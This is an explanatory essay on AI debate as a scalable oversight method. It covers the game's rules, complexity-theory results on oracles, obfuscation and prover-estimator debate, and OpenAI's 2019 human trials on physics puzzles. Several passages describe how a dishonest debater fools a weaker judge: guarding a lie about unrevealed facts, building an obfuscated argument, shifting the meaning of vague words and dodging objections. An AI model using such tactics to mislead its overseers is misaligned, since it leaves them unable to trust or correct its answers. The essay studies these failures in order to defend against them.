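# Questions That AI Debate Cannot Settle by Argument Alone

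## How AI debate works and which questions it leaves open

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks the winner, which is rewarded in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped it would produce systems whose answers people could rely on even when nobody could find or check them unaided.

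### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People grade or compare outputs, and training makes the kind they rate highly more common. This works as long as people can recognise a good output, which they can often do even when they couldn't produce one themselves. For example, most people can see whether a robot landed a backflip, even though they couldn't make it do one. The method runs into difficulty when an output looks right but contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

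In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training AI on human judgments to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect physics. An AI can give wrong answers under such incentives without any bad intent. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human ratings may have no notion of truth apart from whatever answers people rate best.

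Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. A second AI system can point out flaws in the first one's answer, but the criticism may also have flaws that the judge cannot see, and so may the reply to it. In a debate, the two systems keep responding to each other until they reach a point the judge can decide.

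### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

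The judge also needs an instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. In OpenAI's short announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compare the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

In a standard example of AI debate, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The traveller leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing further that could change the traveller's mind, Alice resigns and Bob wins.

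The debate continues even if the traveller feels ready to decide. After the opening answers, a traveller who had forgotten about the passport might have thought Bali was obviously right. One turn later, Alaska might have looked right to someone who had never heard of the expedited service. Debaters also may not switch to a new answer. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on the third turn, Bob should have won, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate on a single line of argument, though it would be silly in ordinary conversation, where people learn from each other as they talk.

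That single line leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including the beaches, the mild Alaskan summer, the cost of the flight and the jet lag. All the possible statements and replies form a tree, with each statement branching into every possible reply. The right answer depends on the whole tree, which is far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through it. The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from that path because strong opponents chose it. If Alice's best attack on Bali fails, her weaker attacks would presumably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on all possible continuations, yet a novice who can only count the score learns something about that move from one game between strong players.

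The debate stops at a leaf claim, a small claim that the judge must decide directly. In the example, the leaf claim is that the expedited service takes two weeks, which the traveller can look up without forming a view on Alaska versus Bali. Debate can narrow much larger disputes in the same way. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagined two debaters that each write a 300-page book, one with a malicious argument hidden in the middle. The opponent only has to point to the passage, so the judge reads a page instead of a book. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power can settle far more problems this way than it could by checking answers alone.

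### Why training should favour honest answers

Debaters are rewarded for winning, whether or not they are honest. The hope that they will learn to win by telling the truth rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, a system that plays against copies of itself many times will learn that false answers lose, and both sides will settle on the answer they can best defend. They can do this because neither is assigned a side. Whether the claim holds for a given judge and subject is an empirical question, as the three researchers say themselves.

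A single debate transcript proves little. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a debater's victory supports its answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Trust in the answer therefore has to come from the debaters' training. Once training has worked, users may not need the debate and can take the system's opening answer, because the system has learned to open with an answer it could defend. People also don't need to judge every training debate, because a separate model can learn to predict their verdicts.

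To find out what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge may question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023. Consultancy resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. A consultant arguing for Bali could keep talking about beaches, and the passport would come up only if the traveller thought to ask. Some research also uses the word "debate" for several models that discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes that method from one in which a judge decides between opposing arguments.

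### The coin that nobody reveals

Debate can draw out only what the debaters know. Barnes described the aim as finding out everything the model knows, and added that this will not stop a robot from walking off a cliff if it does not know what cliffs are. The debaters must also convey what they know in a form the judge can trust.

Irving and colleagues ran into this limit when they considered questions with too much material for a judge to read, such as whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory of the early universe. They solved this by letting the debaters reveal small pieces of the material, but the pieces have to be genuine. Their own counterexample is that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

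Suppose both debaters have seen how a coin landed and the judge has not. Alice says heads and Bob says tails. Both claims fit equally well with everything else the judge knows, and neither implies anything else the judge could check. Asking more questions does not help, because the liar keeps reporting the wrong face. The judge can only guess, and training on those guesses would reward the lie as often as the truth.

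A dispute about a photograph is easier to settle than one about a coin because the parts of a photograph constrain one another. In another of Irving and Askell's examples, the debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot. The liar now needs another lie to protect the first, and eventually a single pixel that neither side can fake may settle the debate. Because a coin has no surrounding details to check a claim against, Irving and Askell say that any useful test of debate must include some facts that the judge can recognise as true or look up.

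One way to tell whether a question shares the coin's difficulty is to imagine a judge with perfect reasoning and unlimited patience. Irving and colleagues discuss a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one lemma and then to one step of logic. A real judge may still get that step wrong, or lose track of a hundred-statement debate because they can hold only three statements in mind. The perfect judge would get it right, because the proof is only hard to follow and the transcript contains everything needed, but would do no better than anyone else on the hidden coin.

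No measurement or later event would answer a question of value, such as whether warmth matters more than cost. The traveller can answer it for this one holiday, and a personal preference may serve as the leaf claim. Questions of value are harder to settle between people, and Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about what is good to remain even after ideal reflection. Argument can still reveal a bias, for example in an employer who rates two otherwise identical résumés differently because of the name at the top. Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of the scope of their proposal.

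### Four kinds of open question

In the coin example, someone could lift the hand and show the coin. Often nobody in the debate can check the answer so directly. The outcome may lie in the future, or the answer may depend on an experiment nobody has run or data nobody has collected. The fact may exist somewhere without either debater knowing it. Or a debater may have learned a pattern from a great deal of data without being able to argue for it. A single question can involve more than one of these problems.

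The first case is the traveller who asks whether next Friday's flight to Bali will leave on time. Debaters can argue from the airline's record, the weather or an announced strike. They can also expose contradictions. A debater who puts the chance of a punctual departure at 90 per cent, but grants that half of the airline's Friday flights leave late, would need to explain the difference. Such arguments can narrow the range of sensible probabilities. But the leaf claim will concern the airline's record or the date of the strike, so a judge who checks it is checking a reason for the forecast and cannot yet check whether the flight leaves on time.

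Chance makes debates harder to judge, a problem that Irving and colleagues describe but leave open. They observe that when a process has random steps, a dishonest debater can choose the accidents so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. For example, a crew member falls ill, the replacement gets stuck in traffic, and the plane misses its slot. The opponent can respond with an equally plausible story that ends the other way, which suggests that such stories cannot settle the question. But a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a reasonable forecast.

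If nobody has tested two new sun creams side by side in sea water, somebody has to run that test to find out which lasts longer, and waiting will not help. The debaters can compare ingredients, catch claims that conflict with known chemistry, and work out which test would separate their positions. Help with choosing a test is useful because tests cost money and a badly chosen one may settle nothing. But if the known facts leave both answers possible, more skilful argument can only explain better why they do. Buhl and colleagues allow for testing in their sketch of an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One copy of the system advises the staff and cannot run code, while a second copy can run code in an offline data centre.

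Other questions depend on facts that exist but that neither debater has, such as whether a traveller's old passport is in the desk or in a suitcase in the attic. Argument can rule places out (the traveller used the passport after the suitcase went upstairs) and suggest where to look first, but the judge may mistake an opponent's silence for evidence. Irving gives the example of a debate about whether any black swan exists, when there is exactly one in the world. A debater who denies it should lose as soon as the opponent points to the swan, but if the opponent is too weak to find it, the false denial may well win. A single path of argument is informative because a strong opponent would have exposed any flaw, but this reasoning covers only the flaws that the opponent is able to find. Irving and colleagues would therefore let a debater admit ignorance and win by defending the admission.

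In the remaining case, the debater may know the answer but be unable to explain why it is right. Irving's everyday example is a forecaster who has looked at all the past weather and reports that "it just feels like it's going to rain tomorrow". Machine learning is very good at picking up such patterns, but debate has no natural way to handle them. Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about whether to approach a physics problem through energy or through forces. Each says that its own approach has worked better on past problems, and neither can say why. To check, the judge would have to go through all the past problems, and do so again for each similar dispute.

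Debate can handle simple statistics. To find the average height of everyone in the world, a debate could split the population in half, ask for the average of each half, pursue the half in dispute, and split again. With about eight billion people, getting down to one person takes roughly 33 rounds. Irving described a much shorter method, which is to pick one person at random and penalise the debater by the square of the difference between the claimed average and that person's height. The expected penalty is the variance of people's heights plus the square of the error in the claim, so the debater does best by stating the true average at the start. This method requires someone to measure the person, and it does not carry over easily to the forecaster's feeling about rain, which summarises many cases without being the average of anything.

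Debaters can argue about whether a learned pattern is plausible. Barnes imagined an image classifier whose training pictures of huskies all had snow in the background, so it might learn to identify huskies by the snow. Someone who knows roughly what dogs are, but nothing about breeds, would still find a rule about fur and pointed ears more believable than a rule about snow. Argument can therefore rule out some bad patterns, but it cannot show which of two believable patterns has been right more often. Barnes and colleagues say they neither expect nor require debate to work when a debater's whole explanation is that the evidence points one way for unknown reasons.

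## What complexity theory says about facts outside the argument

A judge working alone may fail to settle either the thousand-page proof or the hidden coin, but debate can help only with the proof. Complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, can make this difference exact. Theorists replace the human judge with a simple computer program and work out which questions a debate before that program can settle. The answer depends heavily on what the debaters already know.

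### Debates in which the question contains all the facts

In the original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues let the judge be any program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. This is the usual standard for a practical computation. The questions that such a program can answer by itself make up the class P. It can settle more questions if an AI system proposes a solution for it to check. For example, filling in an enormous sudoku is hard, but checking a completed one is easy. Problems whose solutions are easy to check make up the class NP.

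Adding an opponent further extends the range of problems the judge can settle. Suppose Alice argues for yes and makes a statement x about the question q, Bob replies with y, and the judge H then returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice can win if there is some x for which H returns 1 whatever Bob replies. In logical notation, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in a much larger class called PSPACE.

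PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse its memory, so a polynomial amount is enough to work through exponentially many cases one at a time. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running a simulation for an exponential number of steps if each step has only one possible outcome.

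Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting all the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and says how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one of the halves, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. They keep halving until Alice's claim is about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. For a limit of 100 digits, this takes about 332 halvings, while checking every number would take more tests than any computer could ever run.

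In all these examples, the question determines every fact in dispute, such as which numbers are prime under the rules of arithmetic or who has won under the rules of Go. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can work out everything they need without observing anything.

### Adding an oracle

Most questions that people ask also depend on judgement or observation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models this by adding an oracle, a function that takes a string of bits as a query and returns one bit in a single step. Nobody can inspect how it reaches its answer. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it also covers search results, readings from cameras and sensors, and the output of other software.

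Some of the best-known results in complexity theory fail when an oracle is added. One is IP = PSPACE, a 1992 theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The method needs a precise mathematical definition of the problem, such as the code of a program, so it fails in general once the computation can consult an oracle. Human judgement poses the same difficulty, because nobody can write out its code. Competition between two provers partly makes up for this. If Alice misreports the oracle's answer, Bob can point to that query, and the judge can put the same query to the oracle.

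Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if both the debaters and the judge need little computation. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge's running time may grow only in proportion to the length of the question and of a single query. The number of queries must grow more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally stays constant. Winning means that the judge accepts a true claim with a probability above one half and a false claim with a probability below one half, with a fixed gap between the two. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes errors rarer.

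In the basic protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, including every answer she says the oracle gave. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of queries the judge needs stays constant whether the computation has a thousand steps or a billion. The debaters' work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. The protocol relies on cross-examination, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers. It could be used to check a long contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. A person would read a few disputed sentences instead of the entire document.

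For this to work, the debaters must be able to write out the full argument so that a very patient person could check it from beginning to end. They must also know what the oracle would answer. The judge can use so few queries only because the debaters also query the oracle, at every step that requires it. In practice, the debaters are models that predict how a human rater would respond, based on what they have learned about people. A model can plausibly do this when the query is whether a study has an obvious flaw. If the query is for a sensor reading that nobody has taken, the model may have nothing to base a prediction on, and in that case the theorem no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may assume the debaters are too powerful, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

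### A list of 1,024 hidden bits

An invented example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much depends on what the debaters know. Someone tosses a fair coin 1,024 times, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and locks the list in a cabinet. The judge can look up one entry at a time but has reason to keep lookups to a minimum. The question is whether the number of 1s is even. Suppose it is odd, and Alice says it is even.

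Suppose Alice falsely claims that a list of 1,024 zeros and ones contains an even number of 1s, and both debaters have read the list. Bob asks her whether each half contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Her two answers have to add up to an even total, so exactly one of them is false, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten halvings Alice has made a false claim about a single entry. The judge looks it up and Alice loses. If Alice had told the truth throughout, the lookup would have confirmed her claim. Either way, the judge reads one entry out of 1,024.

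Now suppose that nobody has read the list. Alice guesses that the total is even and then guesses at each half. Ten halvings again lead to a claim about one entry, but this claim is also a guess. It will be wrong half the time whether or not Alice's first answer was right, so the judge learns nothing about the total by looking up the entry. Further lookups do not help until the last one. After 1,023 lookups, the judge knows whether those entries contain an even or an odd number of 1s, but the remaining entry is equally likely to change the answer or leave it alone, so the judge still has only a 50 per cent chance of being right. The last lookup settles the question, but the judge could have made all 1,024 lookups without the debate.

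If only Alice has read the list, she can lie with little risk. At each halving she makes a false claim about one half and a true claim about the other, and Bob has to guess which is false. If he picks the true one, she tells the truth from then on. Bob must guess correctly ten times in a row to catch her, so on average he succeeds in one debate out of 1,024.

The judge must also be able to reach every entry. If one entry is missing, Alice can place her lie there, and Bob can only lead the judge to a gap. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). If an answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge's procedure must too, even though the judge reads only a few of those bits in any one debate. They deduce that for an input of n bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits of the input and the debate. For the list,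 that is ten bits, just enough to record which half Bob chose each time. They also show that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can settle essentially everything in PSPACE, again if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Chance and the build-up of small errors

Halving works for a simulation only when each step has one correct outcome. With random steps, a dishonest debater can choose the chance events, as in the story of the delayed flight. Irving and colleagues mention a formal solution, which is to fix all the random numbers in advance as part of the question. The simulation can then run in only one way, and the PSPACE result applies again. But the debaters would have to predict exactly how those numbers play out, and Irving and colleagues doubt that any practical system could learn to do so, especially for a chaotic process. An honest debater may sometimes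 be able to expose the trick by finding a quantity that drifts further from its expected value than chance can plausibly explain, such as 700 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, but Irving and colleagues do not expect such a quantity to exist in every case.

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent either debater from controlling the outcomes of random steps. At each such step, Alice states the probability of an event. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two, drop any whole part, and use the result to decide whether the event happens. The outcome is random as long as at least one of them chooses their number at random. Alice can still state a false probability, but Bob can stop the debate when she does. The judge then puts the same query to the oracle many times and compares the results with Alice's figure.

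They illustrate this with an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and says there is a three in four chance that a human rater would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in such probabilities can add up. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them fails. Alice says that no step can fail, but each one fails one time in 1,000. She is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point at each step, yet the plan fails 63 per cent of the time. Bob could point to any step, and the judge would still need thousands of samples to notice the error.

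The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in the oracle can affect the final result. If two oracles' answer probabilities differ by at most δ on every query, swapping one for the other can change the probability that the computation ends in "yes" by at most K times δ, for some fixed number K. In the fragile plan, K is about 1,000, the same as the number of steps. The number of queries the judge needs grows with the square of K, so the protocol saves work on a computation of T steps only if K is well below the square root of T, which is about 32 for a plan with 1,000 steps.

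Even when K is small, the "constant" number of queries may be impractical. Under the theorem, this number does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. In the protocol as Brown-Cohen and colleagues write it, the judge samples the disputed step millions of times when K is 1.

The check also assumes that the oracle can answer the same query repeatedly, with independent results. A large pool of raters can do this, but next Friday's flight to Bali will leave only once, and we cannot tell from one departure whether 75 or 60 per cent was the better forecast.

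### Flaws that are too costly to find

Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two very large random primes. A quick test can establish that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Finding them would take so long that RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty.

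Alice nevertheless says that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which. If he picks a range at random, it will probably be one that contains no factor. Alice can therefore win the debate by defending a claim that both of them know is false. The same problem arose outside mathematics, in earlier experiments with debate.

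The unread list of coin tosses leads to a similar stalemate for a different reason. In both cases Bob can say only that there may be a mistake somewhere. With the large number, everything needed to find the mistake is in the number. A fast enough computer or a better factoring method would expose it, and a debater with unlimited computing power would find it at once. No computer can work out what is on the unread list, because nothing the debaters know depends on it, so somebody has to open the cabinet and read it. A judge who sees only the transcript may be unable to tell whether more computing or a measurement is needed.

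Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument. She could not do this for the false claim about the large number, because she would have to go through every possible factor. But the rule is also hard on honest debaters. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This loses much of the appeal of debate, which was that the two sides needed to go into detail only where they disagreed.

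### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 in an attempt to deal with obfuscation without writing everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next claim to break down.

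In each new round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's earlier figure for the claim conflicts with his figures for its parts and she correctly said whether the earlier figure was too high or too low. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's figures. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in an inconsistency gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are true. Alice will most likely pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She gains very little, and Bob's estimates already imply that her argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove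 that a Bob with not too much more computing power than Alice can keep her from gaining in this way on average. The computing power he needs rises quickly with the number of subclaims in a round, roughly eightfold for each additional one, so that number has to stay small.

An honest Alice's task is now harder, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many subclaims at once. The theorem therefore guarantees her success only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of changing, however the changes are correlated. When ρ is small, slight doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to serious doubt about the conclusion.

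For example, suppose Alice says that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the total, would have to switch sides. If the faulty studies are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being among them. A 1/4 chance of error in each one is therefore enough to overturn the majority with certainty, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A contract that fails if any clause is wrong is much less stable. Suppose it has 100 clauses and exactly one, chosen at random, is always wrong. Each clause then has only a 1 per cent chance of error, but the contract is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

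The current definition of stability dates from July 2026. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the original three authors for the revised paper, found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one subclaim is given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

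When Alice has no stable way to break down a claim, the protocol rejects her argument, even if the claim is true and both debaters know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when they are this fragile. A rejection is therefore no evidence that the claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle delicate mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

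Stability also does not make up for missing knowledge. An honest Alice can secure her reward only if she can answer every subclaim that comes up. If she can only guess at a yes-or-no question and is right half the time, a well-trained Bob can hold her average reward to about half of what a knowledgeable Alice could secure. Developers could notice the low average, but the guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so they could not use it to determine whether a particular verdict was right.

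### Random checks in place of knowledge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob first checks whether her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If it is, she loses immediately. If not, he chooses a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

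Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when a majority do not. At least a quarter of the papers she lists must then be false entries, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one if he checks a single listed paper at random. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single false entry would be enough to change the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol does not allow her to rely on such a narrow majority.

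The chance of catching a lie shrinks as the debate gets deeper, but far more slowly than the number of claims grows. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of exposing a false answer, and about 4,700 debates would give a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. This guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. Prover-estimator debate does not guarantee either of these things.

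Bob does not need to know which of Alice's subclaims are false if the argument is robust and the judge can look up the claims at the bottom, because random checks can take the place of that knowledge. Alice still has to know the right answers to win every time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query the human judge and cannot look inside the judgement. The number of queries must grow in line with ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. For the list of coin tosses, ρ is 2 at each halving, because a mistake about either half changes the answer. Ten halvings therefore require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, queries, which is as many as reading the whole list would take.

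An opponent may be unnecessary when a computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, construct single-prover proofs for such computations. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also covers only robust computations, which lets it avoid the failure of IP = PSPACE in the presence of an oracle. To lie about a robust majority in a long list, a lone prover would have to falsify many entries, and random checks would probably find one of them, whereas they could miss a single false entry.

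### When the oracle is wrong or has no answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work on debate usually treats human judgements as correct by definition. If every rater overlooks the same flaw in a study, a debate can satisfy the theorem and still reach the wrong answer. The paper instead treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Users of the method have to supply both rates.

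Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, examine how wrong verdicts affect training. In their model, the debaters must learn the judge's standards from successive verdicts and never see the correct answers. Suppose that with a reliable judge the best learning strategy makes at most d mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which k wrong verdicts lead to on the order of d times k mistakes. In standard online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each guess, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. In one of their simpler examples, debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. If the judge errs k times on average, they can make at least 1.5k mistakes.

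These results are for debaters who cooperate to learn. The lower bounds also apply to competing debaters, because a cooperating pair could always make the same moves. Occasional errors by the judge could therefore do damage out of proportion to their number in debate training.

Lechner and colleagues also question whether computing power is the right model of an advanced AI system's advantage over its judge. They think it unlikely that any system will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, however intelligent it becomes. When AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, they think it has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. If they are right, the judge will often lack facts and patterns that the debater has learned from data, and we can learn little about that kind of advantage from a theorem about debaters with unlimited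 computing power.

These models do not cover an experiment that nobody has run, because a formal oracle answers every query. Theorists can count an oracle's wrong answers and calculate their effect, but if there is no answer, the judge cannot carry out the final check on which every protocol depends. The best outcome may then be a successful admission of ignorance. Irving and colleagues describe one case in which a debater could prove such an admission. The debaters have 100 moves to establish who would win a long game, and Alice says that this is too few to tell. They play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Alice proves her claim if Bob has not won after 100 moves.

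The judge can also test whether Bob knows what is on the list of coin tosses. If Bob says he has read it, the judge can ask him for ten entries and look them up. Somebody who has read the list will get all ten right, while a guesser will do so once in 1,024 attempts on average. But the test works only if the judge can look up the entries, so it would not help if Bob claimed to know how 1,024 coins will land next year.

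## Trials with human experts, and knowledge that cannot be put into an argument

The theorems about debate replace the judge with a computer program. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in every role. Two people who understood a question well stood in for the AI systems, one defending the right answer honestly and the other trying to win with a wrong one. The judge, who knew less than either, had to pick the right answer. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that if laypeople cannot get correct answers from human experts this way, they will probably also struggle with AI systems that know more than any expert.

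### Physics puzzles with a ten-minute limit

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried questions about a text, but preferred physics because the puzzles depend on concepts that confuse the judge. People who supervise advanced AI will often face concepts that confuse them too.

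In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and paid online workers judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. Even very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

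The team then aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. A small improvement over no debate would not have been enough, because the case for debate depends on honesty having a large and systematic advantage. A high target was also quicker to test than a statistical comparison.

Barnes later told Filan, the host of AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team mostly debated among themselves and changed the rules whenever they found a way to win dishonestly. The trials therefore produced a list of failures and attempted fixes, but no success rate to compare with the target.

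### How dishonest debaters escaped

An honest debater is supposed to win by showing the judge the flaw in the other side's argument. In free-form debates this often failed. In a debate about floating ice, one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections still needed an answer. Some dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in a misleading way, so they could reach the wrong answer using only true statements.

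To stop this, the team made the debaters narrow their dispute. The two sides wrote short arguments at the same time, and each could object to parts of the other's. They then debated one of the disputed objections in the same way, and continued until the judge had only a very specific claim to decide. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, which made it easier to exploit vague wording.

For example, one dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. If the honest debater denied that displacement increased, the dishonest one said they had meant the ice alone, more of which was now under water. If the honest debater denied that any water would spill, the dishonest one said they had meant the ice and the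 air together. Neither meaning makes both steps of the argument true, but it was hard to show this to a judge in a few words.

The team addressed this problem by letting a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which step is now under attack, so it cannot choose whichever meaning is convenient. Nobody can copy a person, so the team imitated the rule by going back to an earlier point in the debate if an answer seemed to depend on what had happened since. They found cross-examination promising in several debates. It did not help with an early case of an obfuscated argument, a dispute about water squirting from pipes in which the honest debater was fairly sure that the other side was wrong but could not find the mistake.

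### The slinky question

The team wanted questions that the debaters could reliably answer and that attentive judges often got wrong. Each question also needed one clearly right answer, which ruled out several that had looked promising. When the team tried to construct a dishonest argument for these, they found that the question was vague and the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable. The debaters also had to know the answer because they understood the problem, not merely because they had seen what happens.

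A question about slinkies, the loose springs sold as toys, did not meet this last requirement. Slinkies can behave in ways most people would not predict, and videos showed beyond doubt what happened in the case the team had chosen. But neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why it happened, and it seemed to them that nobody really understood it. Barnes and colleagues dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work on evidence without an explanation.

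A judge who can watch the video doesn't need a debate about what the slinky does. If the judge cannot watch it, the honest debater can only report having seen it, but the dishonest debater can give a plausible explanation of why a slinky should behave as most people expect. This explanation must contain a mistake, but an honest debater who does not understand slinkies may be unable to find it. The debate could then make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

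Leaving such questions out made sense, because the team was looking for the easiest cases in which debate should work but didn't. But it also meant that even if judges had reached 90 per cent, the result would have applied only to things that experts understand well enough to explain. Much of what an AI model learns is harder to explain, as the slinky question was.

### Rules of thumb that come from data

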